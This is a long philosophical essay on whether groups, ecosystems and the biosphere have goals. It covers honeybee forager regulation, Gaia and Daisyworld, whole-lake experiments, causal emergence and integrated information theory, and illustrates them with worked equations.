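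Defenders of the superorganism idea cite homeostasis, the maintenance of steady internal conditions. Honeybees keep their developing young at about 34 to 35°C by shivering to warm the nest and fanning to cool it. But each bee could just be correcting the temperature around her. In 2004, Julia Jones and colleagues found that bees with different fathers start fanning at different temperatures, which keeps the hive's temperature steadier because they don't all start at once. Many separate thermostats with slightly different settings would have the same effect.

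The balance between nurses and foragers in a honeybee colony is a better example. A worker usually nurses the young first and starts foraging at about three weeks old. In the 1990s, Zhi-Yong Huang and Gene Robinson showed that young bees start much earlier if the colony lacks foragers. Later work identified part of the mechanism, a chemical called ethyl oleate that foragers carry and that delays the development of younger bees. A shortage of foragers weakens this signal, so younger bees start foraging sooner. The proportion of foragers is a property of the colony, and no bee needs to track it. Researchers have yet to find this kind of error signal in a regenerating flatworm.

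### Four tests for a group goal

The cases suggest four experiments, each of which something without a goal could pass for its own reasons.

- *Substitute members.* Replace some of the animals with others that can fill the same roles. If the group still reaches the same result, the result doesn't depend on a particular leader. The robot that pulled on the ants' load is a partial example. But a traffic jam also survives the replacement of every car.
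- *Remove members and look for compensation.* The others should change what they do in a way that makes up for the loss, as young bees do when foragers disappear. A return to the old state isn't enough. A pond refills after someone takes out a bucket of water, although the stream that feeds it flows exactly as before.
- *Look for sacrifices of local gain.* Find out what each member would do alone, then see whether the group gives up that gain and gets a better result later. The later result is essential, because circling ants sacrifice their lives for nothing. As with the two couples, the result may also be something that every member already wanted.
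- *Disturb a state that only the group can have.* This could be the proportion of foragers or the division of scouts between two sites. If the group restores it, find the signal responsible and hold that signal steady. The correction should then fail.

The last experiment is the most informative because it tests for a goal directly. Honeybee colonies come close to passing it. When researchers fed young bees extra ethyl oleate, the bees started foraging later, as expected if the chemical indicates how many foragers the colony has. A stricter test would remove a colony's foragers while supplying the missing ethyl oleate. If the young bees then failed to replace the foragers, the chemical would be how the colony measures its number of foragers, and the goal would be hard to attribute to any single bee.

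## Gaia and the question whether ecosystems have goals

Natural selection has acted on whole honeybee colonies for millions of years, because colonies that manage their foragers badly leave fewer daughter colonies. Ecosystems have no comparable history, because the species in a lake, for example, reproduce separately and often eat one another. The biosphere, meaning all life on Earth, has no parents, offspring or known rivals. In the 1970s, the British chemist James Lovelock and the American microbiologist Lynn Margulis nevertheless proposed that living things jointly regulate conditions on the planet. Lovelock called this system Gaia, after the Greek goddess of the Earth.

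### Four claims under one name

People use the name "Gaia hypothesis" for at least four claims:

1. *Influence.* Life changes the planet's air, water, rocks and climate.
2. *Stability.* Life reduces how much these conditions vary.
3. *Habitability.* Life has kept the planet fit to live on when it would otherwise have become unfit.
4. *Purpose.* The biosphere acts in order to keep the planet habitable.

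Life could strongly influence a planet's conditions and still make them less stable. A stable planet may be barely habitable, as when ice covers it from pole to pole and reflects the sunlight that could melt it. Life could also keep a planet habitable by accident.

The claim that life influences the environment is no longer controversial, as Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) point out in *Daisyworld*. The main dispute is about purpose. In *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, Hermida and Okasha (2025) ask whether life regulates the environment for its own benefit or whether a habitable Earth is a lucky by-product. The ecologist Tyler Volk accepts the by-product view but calls his position a development of Gaia theory, while Hermida and Okasha think it amounts to rejecting the theory. They also argue that stability alone needs no special explanation, because any planet that absorbs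 sunlight and gives off heat should settle into a steady state.

### Lovelock and Margulis's evidence

Lovelock came to the idea in the 1960s, while advising NASA on how to look for life on Mars. Earth's air contains both oxygen and methane, which react with each other, so something must keep replacing them. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (Boyle, 2025) describes a thought experiment based on this. If samples of Earth's air and surface rock were sealed in a container for 10,000 years, both would change considerably, while Martian samples would stay roughly the same.

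This is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that life stabilises anything. To argue that it does, Lovelock and Margulis relied more on the history of the climate. The Sun is now 25 to 30 per cent brighter than when life began, yet Earth has had liquid water throughout. Boyle also lists feedbacks that stabilise oxygen, greenhouse gases and nutrients, and notes that organisms recycle essential elements far more than one would expect a lifeless planet to. In their 1974 paper, Lovelock and Margulis went as far as the fourth claim, describing a homeostasis "by and for the biosphere".

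### The evolutionary objections

Ford Doolittle, a molecular biologist in Canada, published the first major evolutionary critique of the Gaia hypothesis in 1981. He later recalled finding Lovelock's book on Gaia charming but "deeply wrongheaded" about natural selection. Margulis helped him publish his review and then published a reply to it.

Doolittle's main objection was that cheats would prosper. A species that helped to regulate the climate might benefit only after thousands or millions of years, and mutants that stopped helping would have replaced it long before then. Suppose that making a cooling gas costs an alga 1 per cent of its growth in each generation. A mutant that doesn't make the gas starts as one cell in a million. It will make up half the population after

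ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390 generations

which takes less than four years if the algae divide once a day.

Richard Dawkins added a second objection in 1982, which Meynell and Lopez quote at length in *Gaia*. Animals regulate their bodies well because those that regulated them badly left fewer offspring. For planets to evolve regulation this way, the universe would have to contain many dead planets whose regulation had failed, and the successful planets would have to reproduce by seeding others with life.

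The objection that cheats would take over applies only when producing an effect makes an organism less likely to survive or reproduce. Plants release oxygen as waste when they make sugar, and a plant that held it in would gain nothing. By-products can therefore change a planet for billions of years without cheats taking over. But natural selection gives us no reason to expect these changes to be good for life as a whole.

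### Daisyworld

Lovelock answered the critics with a model of an imaginary planet. Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, give its equations. Daisyworld has no clouds and almost no greenhouse effect. Its only plants are black daisies, which absorb more sunlight than bare ground does, and white daisies, which absorb less. Both kinds grow best at 22.5°C and stop growing below 5°C or above 40°C. Their growth rate at temperature *T* is

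β(T) = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²

Let *B* and *W* be the fractions of the planet that black and white daisies cover, *x* the fraction that is still bare, and *T₁* and *T₂* the temperatures of the black and white patches. Daisies die at a rate of 0.3, so

dB/dt = B × (x × β(T₁) − 0.3)

dW/dt = W × (x × β(T₂) − 0.3)

The planet's albedo, *A*, is the fraction of sunlight it reflects. Black patches reflect 0.25, bare ground 0.5 and white patches 0.75, so

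A = 0.25B + 0.5x + 0.75W

The planet's average temperature follows from the star's brightness and the albedo. A black patch is always 10 degrees warmer than a white one.

If both kinds of daisy survive and their areas have stopped changing, they must be growing at the same rate. The growth curve is symmetrical, so one kind must be as far above 22.5°C as the other is below it. Since they differ by 10 degrees, the black patches are at 27.5°C and the white ones at 17.5°C, however bright the star is. Solving the equations for three levels of brightness gives:

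| Star's brightness | Lifeless planet | Planet with daisies | Black cover | White cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6°C | 24.6°C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 26.9°C | 21.8°C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 40.9°C | 20.1°C | 10% | 58% |

As the star brightens by 50 percent, the lifeless planet warms by about 30 degrees, while the planet with daisies cools by 4 to 5 degrees because white daisies spread and reflect the extra light.

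Watson and Lovelock stress that the system contains no physical reference temperature. It still has a set point, in the same sense as *E. coli*'s baseline. If *M* is the temperature midway between those of the black and white patches, then the growth equations give

d/dt ln(W/B) = 0.0653 × x × (M − 22.5)

The ratio of white to black daisies thus holds a running total of past errors, as the methyl groups do in *E. coli*. Daisyworld is an integral controller whose set point is a midpoint of 22.5°C. Boyle compares it with the body's control of blood sugar, in which insulin and glucagon have opposite effects.

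The regulation has limits. By the same equations, black daisies disappear when the star's brightness passes about 1.36, and white daisies survive alone until about 1.56, when they die out all at once and the temperature jumps from about 31°C to 62°C. White daisies can't return until the star has dimmed to about 1.22, because the planet is much hotter without them.

### What Daisyworld proves and assumes

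The Daisyworld model shows that living things can regulate a planet's temperature without foresight or competition between planets. No daisy gives up anything for the others. In cold conditions, black daisies spread because each is warmer than its white neighbours, and their spread warms the planet as a by-product.

The model assumes, however, that what helps a daisy also corrects the climate. If the daisies instead warmed the planet by releasing a greenhouse gas, the warmth would reach every daisy equally, so one that made the gas would have no advantage over its neighbours. If making the gas reduced that daisy's growth or reproduction, selection would remove the trait. The American earth scientist James Kirchner argued in 2002 that natural selection favours whatever gives an organism an advantage over its neighbours, regardless of what it does to the environment they share.

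Watson and Lovelock had already tried reversing one of the effects by supposing that white clouds formed over the warm black daisies, so that these daisies now cooled the planet. White daisies died out, but the black ones still held the temperature fairly steady, though below their optimum. If the planet became too cold, there were fewer daisies, so fewer clouds formed and more sunlight reached the ground. Watson and Lovelock concluded that life stabilises the temperature whether it warms or cools the planet, because every organism grows less well when conditions move too far from its optimum.

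The Daisyworld argument works only if the daisies' preferred temperature stays fixed. In 1998, David Robertson and Jennifer Robinson let this preference evolve, and the daisies adapted to the changing climate instead of regulating it. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) replied that adaptation can also extend the range of conditions in which life persists, and that natural selection on mutations in the daisies' colour can improve regulation. Chemistry also limits how far real organisms can adapt. But in this reply, regulation matters only near the limits of what organisms can tolerate, which is a much weaker claim than that life controls the climate from day to day.

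### The geological record

Even if life could have stabilised the Earth, it may not have done so. Kirchner argued that many biological feedbacks amplify change. For instance, soil microbes release more carbon dioxide as they warm, which causes further warming. He also argued that the Earth seems well suited to life because organisms adapt to the conditions around them, so almost any planet that stayed inhabited would seem comfortable to its inhabitants.

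Toby Tyrrell, an earth scientist at Southampton, made the fullest case against Gaia in his 2013 book *On Gaia*. In Boyle's summary, Tyrrell argues that evolutionary innovations have harmed life's prospects at least as often as they have helped. A slightly warmer Earth with more carbon dioxide would probably support more plant growth, so life does not seem to be keeping temperature or carbon dioxide at the best level. Tyrrell also points out that ice has covered most or all of the planet several times.

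Two of these "snowball" glaciations occurred between about 717 and 635 million years ago. Life may have helped cause an earlier one, more than two billion years ago, if oxygen from microbes destroyed methane that had been keeping the planet warm.

The usual explanation of how the snowballs ended doesn't involve life either. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, and rain slowly removes it by weathering rock, which happens faster in warm conditions. If *C* is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air and oceans, *V* the volcanic supply and *R* the rate of removal, then in the simplest version

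dC/dt = V − R(T)

This loop is also an integral controller. The carbon dioxide level stops changing only at the temperature where *R* equals *V*, so if the Sun brightens, the planet eventually returns to that temperature with less carbon dioxide. On a frozen planet, weathering almost stops, so volcanic carbon dioxide builds up until the ice melts.

A lifeless planet with volcanoes and rain could therefore stabilise its own climate. Roots and microbes affect the loop by speeding up weathering. In 1989, David Schwartzman and Volk estimated that if life makes weathering ten times faster, Earth is about 15 degrees cooler than it would be without life. In this case, life lowers the set point but doesn't cause the temperature to return to it.

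Defenders of Gaia reply that imperfect regulation is still regulation, and that it has improved since the Snowball Earth glaciations. This is reasonable, but Boyle points out that there is no agreed way to weigh the successes against the failures. It would help to specify in advance how large a departure from habitable conditions would count against the hypothesis.

Tyrrell attributes much of life's long survival on Earth to luck. We could exist only on a planet where life survived, so its survival here doesn't show that survival was likely. In 2020 he simulated 100,000 planets with randomly chosen climate feedbacks, running each one 100 times with different random shocks. About 9 per cent of the planets stayed habitable for three billion years in at least one run, but only one planet did so in every run. The same planets tended to succeed repeatedly, which shows that feedbacks improved their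 chances, but most successes also needed luck.

Boyle suggests that the Gaia hypothesis makes the testable prediction that life elsewhere will always occur with a planet-wide chemical imbalance like Earth's. Finding long-lasting life without such an imbalance would count against his version of the hypothesis. Finding the imbalance wherever there is life would be weaker evidence for it, because any large biosphere would disturb its atmosphere, whether or not it regulated anything.

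### Selection by survival alone

Doolittle has since become much more sympathetic to Gaia. In 2014 he argued that natural selection can act on things that do not reproduce, if some last longer than others. Suppose that 1,000 planets have life and half of them have a stabilising feedback. Every billion years, life survives on 90 per cent of the inhabited planets with the feedback but on only 50 per cent of those without it. After four billion years, about 328 of the first group and 31 of the second will still have life. The share of inhabited planets with the feedback will have risen from 50 to 91 per cent, although no planet has reproduced.

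Hermida and Okasha accept that this can count as natural selection, but they object to applying it to a single planet. In the example, someone who knew only that her own planet had stayed inhabited could be 91 per cent confident that it had the feedback. That inference is sound, but selection did not produce the feedback on her planet. Selection changed which planets were left, and that requires more than one planet.

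Meynell and Lopez describe Doolittle's way of finding a population on Earth. All known life descends from one common ancestor, whose contemporaries left no surviving descendants. One can therefore treat all present life as the only surviving lineage out of many. But because those lineages shared a planet, a trait that kept the Earth habitable would have helped the rival lineages just as much, so it can't explain why ours outlasted them.

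Another proposal, made by Timothy Lenton and colleagues in 2018, needs only one planet. They argued that ordinary natural selection can produce nutrient recycling locally and some regulation within ecosystems. At the global scale, an organism's effects spread too far and too slowly to come back to it in particular, so they appealed to "sequential selection". In this process, life that destabilises its environment suffers extinctions and the system reorganises, until it happens on an arrangement that lasts.

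For example, suppose that a planet has two arrangements, which are equally likely to follow any collapse. One lasts a million years on average and the other 100 million. The planet will then spend about 99 per cent of its time in the longer-lasting one. Lenton (2025), in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, predicts that the arrangements should become more stable over time and the upheavals between them rarer, and considers this consistent with the available evidence.

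Sequential selection resembles the homeostat, a machine that the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in 1948. Whenever its readings went out of bounds, the homeostat changed its wiring at random until it found wiring that kept them within bounds. Supporters of Gaia could use this comparison to argue that sequential selection also pursues a goal. But the homeostat had parts that checked its readings against fixed limits, while a planet's next arrangement may come about by accident. A bad enough collapse would also end the process by killing all life.

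### Cycles that recruit species

Doolittle's other proposal, from 2017, is that selection may act on processes such as the nitrogen cycle, an idea he calls "It's the song, not the singers". Some microbes turn nitrogen gas into ammonium, others turn ammonium into nitrate, and others turn nitrate back into gas. If the microbes that use ammonium disappeared, ammonium would build up and feed any other microbes that could use it. The cycle can thus draw in replacements and outlast every species that takes part in it, as a song outlasts its singers. Meynell and Lopez compare this with the human gut, where the species vary a good deal from person to person but do much the same work.

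Doolittle sets out three ways to make sense of Gaia as a product of evolution. Biologists could count persistence as well as reproduction, accept the relation between a whole and its parts as a kind of reproduction, or extend Dawkins's focus on genes to processes such as nutrient cycles. He thinks the original hypothesis still makes no sense to most Darwinians without an extension of this kind.

Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025) make the idea of competing cycles more precise. They show theoretically how variants of a biogeochemical cycle could compete through their effects on the climate, and that geochemical feedbacks might make one variant's success irreversible.

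In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) support Gaia but think Doolittle is asking for too much. They argue that a theory of the biosphere must be consistent with natural selection, but selection need not explain it, just as nobody expects particle physics to explain a peacock's tail. They also complain that he overlooks decades of modelling since Daisyworld. In Hywel Williams and Lenton's 2007 flask model, simulated microbes reproduce and mutate under simple rules, and nutrient recycling emerges although the rules don't require it. "Rebel" microbes that alter the environment can then disrupt the community.

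These models support the claims about stability and habitability better than the claim about purpose. A recruited species fills a gap because it can survive there. The cycle continues as a result, but the explanation so far includes nothing that compares the state of the cycle with a set point.

### Experiments on lakes

Ecologists can disturb a whole lake, which makes lakes useful for testing whether an ecosystem has a goal. From 1976, David Schindler and colleagues acidified Lake 223 in Ontario, lowering its pH from 6.8 to 5.0 over eight years. Some small animals disappeared and the fish stopped breeding, but algal growth and the rate of decay did not fall. Algal growth held up because acid-tolerant species replaced some of the algae that declined.

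Another of Schindler's experiments suggests a simpler explanation than competency. In 1973 he divided Lake 226 with a curtain and added carbon and nitrogen to both halves, but phosphorus to only one. The half with phosphorus turned green with algae. If the lake had a set point for its output, something should have brought the growth of algae back down. Instead, output rose with the supply of phosphorus, much as a ball settles in a new place when its bowl is tilted. Lake 223 probably kept up its output because its supplies of nutrients and light had not fallen.

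Lake 227 gave a different result. For decades, the researchers added phosphorus at a constant rate while reducing the nitrogen they added, eventually to zero. Cyanobacteria that can take nitrogen from the air became more common. In 2008 Schindler and colleagues reported that these cyanobacteria had supplied enough nitrogen for algae to keep growing in proportion to the phosphorus. Other ecologists dispute that the cyanobacteria made up the whole shortage.

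The mechanism resembles Daisyworld. Taking nitrogen from the air uses a lot of energy, so microbes that do it have an advantage only when nitrogen is scarce. As they add nitrogen to the water, they lose that advantage. The shortage acts as an error signal, and the change in the mix of species reduces the shortage. No microbe needs to track the lake's ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus. The lake's community therefore has a very simple goal, in the cybernetic sense, that its members lack.

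Many shallow lakes have two stable states. In one, plants hold the mud in place and keep the water clear. In the other, algae and stirred-up mud cloud the water and block the light that plants need. The plants in Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands collapsed once phosphorus rose above about 0.15 milligrams per litre, and came back only after it fell below about 0.10. Because both states resist change, a clear lake's resistance to change is no reason to think that the lake aims to be healthy or that murky water is a failure.

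The other accounts of goals give less reason to think that lakes have them. On the organisational account, a lake's species partly maintain one another, but the basin sets the lake's limits, as a container does for a gas. On the selected-effects account, a lake has no goals because lakes do not reproduce. Laboratory ecosystems can be an exception. In 2000, William Swenson and colleagues grew plants in small pots of soil and used soil from the pots with the most growth to start the next generation. The soil communities responded to this selection over repeated generations, so helping plants grow could count as one of their selected effects.

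On the interpretive account, an ecologist gains little by treating a lake as an agent with beliefs and desires, because she can predict what it will do from its nutrients, light and species.

### Whether the biosphere has a goal

The oceans probably regulate nitrogen in the same way as Lake 227. The ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus in seawater stays close to that in plankton, about 16 atoms to one. Nitrogen-fixing microbes do well when nitrogen is scarce, and other microbes return excess nitrogen to the air. As Boyle notes, both Gaia's strongest advocates and its harshest critics have studied this ratio. Both sides can accept the mechanism, but they disagree about whether it requires anything more than life and its environment affecting each other.

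On the cybernetic account, then, the biosphere contains at least one loop with a set point that belongs to no single organism, but that loop regulates the ocean's nitrogen, not the planet's habitability. Evidence that the biosphere has habitability as a goal would be a loop that responds to threats to life as such and can correct them in more than one way. For example, if a species that cooled the planet died out, the excess warmth should cause other species that cool it by different means to become more common. Nobody has found such a loop. The best-understood regulator of temperature, the weathering of rock, would work on a planet without life.

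The organisational account is more promising for Gaia. Meynell and Lopez argue that Dawkins's objection shows only that the Earth is not a member of an evolving population. In their view, an organism need not belong to such a population, because it is a system of parts that depend on one another and maintain the whole. Animals need oxygen from plants and algae, which need nutrients that microbes recycle. Meynell and Lopez concede that the biosphere may lack the tight integration of organisational closure, but note that plants and fungi are also loosely integrated.

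Even if the biosphere is an organism in this sense, it is hard to say what would count as its failure. A sheep dies if its body gets a few degrees too hot, but the biosphere includes microbes that live in near-boiling springs and others that live in ice. The rise of oxygen poisoned many species but made animals possible. If the biosphere's only goal is for something to survive, nearly every state in its history has met that goal, including the Snowball Earth glaciations. A goal this easy to meet explains very little about why the Earth has its present climate.

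On the selected-effects account, whether Gaia has goals depends on whether persistence selection can apply to a single planet, and Hermida and Okasha's objection seems to me decisive against the simplest version. The interpretive account gives a more mixed answer. Thinking of the Earth as a regulated system led Lovelock to look for something that carried sulphur from the sea back to land, because life on land would otherwise run short of it. On a voyage in 1971 and 1972 he found a likely carrier, dimethyl sulphide, a gas that comes from marine algae.

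In 1987 Lovelock and three colleagues proposed that the same gas regulates the climate. In warmer conditions, algae would release more of it, which would make clouds brighter and cool the sea. Later research did not find enough evidence for the complete feedback loop. An investigator who treated the biosphere as an agent that protects its climate would also not have expected the Snowball Earth episodes. This assumption can suggest what to investigate, but so far it has not led to reliable predictions.

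### Planetary intelligence

In 2022, the astrophysicist Adam Frank, the planetary scientist David Grinspoon and the theoretical physicist Sara Walker proposed that a planet can also have intelligence. They define planetary intelligence as the acquisition and use of collective knowledge on a planetary scale that has become part of how the planet works. They describe four stages. In an immature biosphere, life has little effect on the planet as a whole. In a mature biosphere, life takes part in global feedbacks. An immature technosphere, like ours, alters the planet without maintaining the conditions it depends on, whereas a mature one would maintain them deliberately.

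Frank and his colleagues are most persuasive about technology, because people can measure the state of the whole planet and act on what they find. In 1985, for example, scientists reported a large hole over Antarctica in the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. To prevent worse damage in the decades ahead, governments agreed in 1987 to limit the gases responsible, and manufacturers found substitutes. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

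This is goal-directed regulation of a planet by any of the ordinary tests, but many of the people involved shared the goal and could have stated it. It therefore shows people cooperating on a planetary scale, and doesn't show that the planet had a goal of its own. Photosynthesis had created the ozone layer as a by-product of releasing oxygen, and there is no sign that anything in the biosphere monitored the layer before people did.

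## Whether any level of organisation is privileged

A bacterium restores the activity of its receptors, a honeybee colony replaces lost foragers, and the microbes in a lake can make up for a shortage of nitrogen. If each of these counts as pursuing a goal, goals exist at more than one level of organisation. One level might still matter more than the rest, and a biologist might choose the whole organism while a physicist might choose its particles.

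Denis Noble, a physiologist at Oxford, argued in 2012 that biology has no privileged level of causation. One of his examples is the heartbeat. In his computer models of a heart cell, ion channels change the cell's voltage, and the voltage opens and closes the channels. If he holds the voltage fixed, the rhythm stops, although every channel is still there. Levin makes a similar claim about goals.

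### The argument from successful interventions

One can reconstruct the reasoning as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Investigators find goals by intervening in a system.
2. Interventions on molecules, cells, tissues and whole organisms each succeed, but on different questions.
3. Success of this kind is all the evidence there is for a goal at a given level.
4. Therefore, no level has sole title to goals.

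Whether investigators find goals by intervening depends on what a goal is. On the cybernetic account they do, because they can detect a set point only when something disturbs the system. In mild weather, for example, a room with a thermostat may look just like a room without one. On the selected-effects account, investigators need the system's history, which no intervention reveals. Anyone who holds that account can therefore reject the argument at the outset and favour whichever level natural selection has acted on.

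Plenty of evidence shows that interventions can succeed at several levels. A drug that blocks one mutant protein can treat some leukaemias. Changing the voltage across a planarian's tissues changes how many heads it grows. A trainer can teach a dog to sit by rewarding it with food, without knowing anything about its neurons. Levin also cites evidence that butterflies and moths can remember what they learned as caterpillars, although metamorphosis rebuilds the brain. Someone who knew only how a caterpillar was trained could therefore predict some of the adult's behaviour, which would be very hard to work out from the caterpillar's cells.

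A gene can be a good causal explanation for one effect but not for another. *Genetic causation in complex regulatory systems* (DiFrisco and Jaeger, 2020) argues that a gene makes a specific difference to the molecular control of gene expression, but that it is often not a stable or specific cause of what a whole regulatory network does, because the network's feedback also shapes the result.

A sceptic can object that every one of these interventions is really molecular. SCH-28080 and ivermectin, for example, change a planarian's voltage by acting on particular proteins. But an investigator who knows how voltage affects the worm's heads can make a reasonable guess about a third drug's effect on them, whichever protein that drug acts on. Knowing only which molecules the first two drugs affect would not be enough to make that guess.

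The weakest premise is that successful control is the only evidence for a goal. Schindler controlled the growth of algae in Lake 226 by adding phosphorus, but the result counted against a goal because nothing reversed the growth. Successful control shows that a level contains causes, but evidence of a goal requires testing whether the system counteracts a perturbation.

Strengthening the premise in this way supports the more modest conclusion that investigators have no reason to rule out a level before looking, since evidence of that kind could turn up at any level.

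### Causal emergence

The argument also assumes that tissues and organisms are causes in their own right, not just convenient summaries of what their molecules do. In 2013 the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a test of this assumption in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*. The test uses effective information, which measures how much a system's present state would reveal about its next one if the system were set to each of its possible states equally often. "Causal emergence" occurs when a coarser description of the system has more effective information than a detailed one.

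Suppose that a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves at random to one of those three, possibly staying where it is. If it is in D, it stays in D. Effective information is

EI = H(next state) − H(next state, given the present one)

where *H* is the uncertainty in bits. If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so its uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Knowing that the system is now in A, B or C leaves an uncertainty of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, while knowing that it is in D leaves none. So

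EI (four states) = 2 − (3/4 × 1.585) = 0.81 bits

Now merge A, B and C into a single state, G. G always leads to G, and D always leads to D. If the experimenter sets each half of the time, then

EI (two states) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The coarse description gains 0.19 bits, even though everything in it is also in the detailed description. In *Now published*, an essay for general readers, Hoel compares this with error correction, the encoding that lets a telephone carry a clear message over a noisy channel. Here the noise is the random movement among A, B and C, and merging those states removes it.

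### The choice of interventions

The philosophers Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee objected in 2022 that this result depends on how often the experimenter chooses each state. Hoel's method sets D a quarter of the time in the four-state description but half of the time in the two-state one. If the experimenter keeps the frequency the same, the gain disappears:

| How often the experimenter sets D | EI, four states | EI, two states |
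|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Half of the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The extra 0.19 bits therefore came entirely from the change in frequency. One argument for this change is that someone testing a light switch tries "on" and "off" equally often, regardless of how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each. But this is a convention about experiments, and the system itself may spend far more time in some states than in others.

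Eberhardt and Lee also point out that maximising effective information can merge states that have quite different effects. They compare this with total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of lipoprotein that affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind rises. The best grouping can also change if the investigator observes the system at every second step instead of every step, which is awkward if the grouping is supposed to be a fact about the system.

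### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, agrees that a theory of emergence should not rely on one choice of interventions. His new version starts from two basic features of causes. A cause is sufficient to the extent that the effect follows when the cause occurs, and necessary to the extent that the effect fails to occur without it. He generalises these into "determinism", which is highest when every state has a certain successor, and "specificity", which is highest when the successors are spread evenly over all the states. For a description with *n* states,

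score = determinism + specificity − 1 = EI / log₂ n

The four-state system scores 0.81/2, or 0.41. Merging A and B raises the score to 0.58, and merging C with them raises it to 1. Hoel credits each merger with the gain it brings, 0.17 for the first and 0.42 for the second. The original theory picked out only the best scale, while the new one allows several scales to contribute and measures how evenly the gains are spread among them.

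If the experimenter sets D a quarter of the time in both descriptions, the score still rises, from 0.41 for the four states to 0.81 for the two. The present state carries 0.81 bits about the next in both cases. The score rises only because this amount is divided by the most the system can carry, which is 2 bits with four states and 1 bit with two. Prediction is also easier in the coarse description, because it only involves whether the system will be in G, not which of A, B or C it will be in.

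A fairer comparison uses the same effect for both causes, such as being somewhere in G at the next step. Being in A now is sufficient for this, and so is being in G. But if the system is not in A, and is equally likely to be in B, C or D, it will still be in G at the next step with probability 2/3. The necessity of A is therefore 1/3, whereas the necessity of G is 1. G is the better answer to what caused the effect because it leaves out differences that do not matter. I think this is the most defensible part of the theory, and it is enough to support using voltage to explain a planarian's heads.

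*Consilience in Causation* reports that causal emergence appears in every measure of causation it examined and under different choices of interventions. The result therefore doesn't depend on one formula, but an investigator still has to decide which interventions are relevant to a particular organism.

### Emergence in biological networks

Brennan Klein, Hoel, Levin and their colleagues have looked for causal emergence in maps of protein interactions. *Emergence* (2025) describes their analysis of more than eight million interactions in over 1,800 species. Grouping the proteins generally brought a larger gain in multicellular species than in single-celled ones, as one would expect if higher levels became more important as bodies evolved. However, *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* notes that noise in biological networks can come from measurement as well as from the organisms, so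 differences in map quality could explain part of the result.

In 2025 Federico Pigozzi, Adam Goldstein and Levin reported that Pavlovian conditioning increases causal emergence in models of gene networks. They based their measure on synergy, which is information that several parts carry jointly but no part carries alone. If the result holds in living cells, experience could make a network act more as a unit.

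Hoel objects to measures of this kind in general because they depend on how varied a system's states happen to be. In his example, each component in a ring copies the state of the one before. Every component fully determines what the next one does, but if the ring always starts in the same state, the measured information passing between them is zero. Training changes which states a gene network visits, so an increase in synergy might reflect greater variety rather than stronger causation. One could check this by setting the trained and untrained networks to the same range of states before comparing them.

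### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known reason for thinking that only the lower level causes anything. He was writing about minds and brains, but the argument applies to a flatworm too. If a depolarised wound grows a head, the voltage at any moment consists of particular ions in particular places. Those ions, together with the rest of the worm's molecules, are sufficient for whatever happens next. Unless the head has two complete and separate causes, the voltage contributes nothing further.

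Philosophers who define causes by interventions, notably James Woodward, reply that a cause is something that would change the effect if it were changed. The worm would still grow a head if the ions exchanged places but the voltage stayed the same, but not if the voltage changed enough. Head growth therefore depends on the voltage rather than on the exact arrangement of ions.

Kim could answer that this changes the subject from what produces an effect to what makes a difference to it. But if production is what matters, his argument takes causal power from molecules as well as tissues, because molecules consist of smaller particles. Only the lowest level of physics would then have causal power, and a biologist would have no reason to prefer genes to tissues. Kim tried to avoid this conclusion by pointing out that a large object can have powers that its parts lack, as a ten-kilogram table has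 effects that none of its particles has. This is a sensible reply, but it also allows a tissue to have powers of its own.

Hoel's theory does agree with Kim's view in one case, where every detailed state has one certain successor and no two states share a successor. Merging states then cannot improve the score. Emergence therefore requires either chance or several causes with the same effect. Hoel argues that a complete physics could show this chance to be mere ignorance only in a closed model of the entire universe, and nobody could intervene in such a model from outside. Any experiment on a worm leaves out most of the universe, so its results will always contain some uncertainty.

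### Integrated information theory

Tononi, who helped to develop effective information, also developed integrated information theory, which does privilege one level. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it has integrated information, written Φ. Roughly, Φ measures how much a system's causal influence on itself exceeds what its parts would have separately. Many overlapping systems in a brain have some Φ, including single neurons, groups of neurons and the whole brain. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, only the overlapping system with the most Φ is conscious.

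The postulate rules out countless overlapping minds in a single head. Strangely, it also implies that if engineers connected two people's brains so closely that the pair had more Φ than either brain alone, one new mind would replace both of the original ones. Hoel describes the postulate as perhaps the theory's most controversial. It is also very hard to test, because researchers cannot calculate Φ exactly for anything as large as a brain.

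The postulate concerns consciousness, so even if it is true, a tissue that is not conscious could still have a target shape. It also doesn't rule out Levin's suggestion that there may be something it is like to be an organ, because it applies only to overlapping systems, and a liver shares no parts with the brain region that the theory holds responsible for a person's experience.

### Unity of purpose

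In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha gives a reason to favour whole organisms. He argues that it makes sense to treat something as an agent with a goal only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to the same overall goal. A cheetah's legs, eyes and teeth all help it to survive and reproduce, but the species in a lake share no overall goal.

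Conflict within an organism weakens its unity. Some male house mice carry a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype, which damages sperm that lack it. Males with one copy pass it to most of their offspring, instead of the usual half, but males with two copies are sterile. One part of the mouse thus works against the rest, which makes it harder to say what the whole mouse's evolved traits are for.

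Organisms usually have much more unity than ecosystems or human crowds. But unity comes in degrees, and a honeybee colony or a slug of genetically identical slime-mould cells also has a good deal of it. Okasha's criterion therefore supports starting with the organism in most cases, but it doesn't rule out other levels. It is also less useful for a xenobot, which natural selection never shaped.

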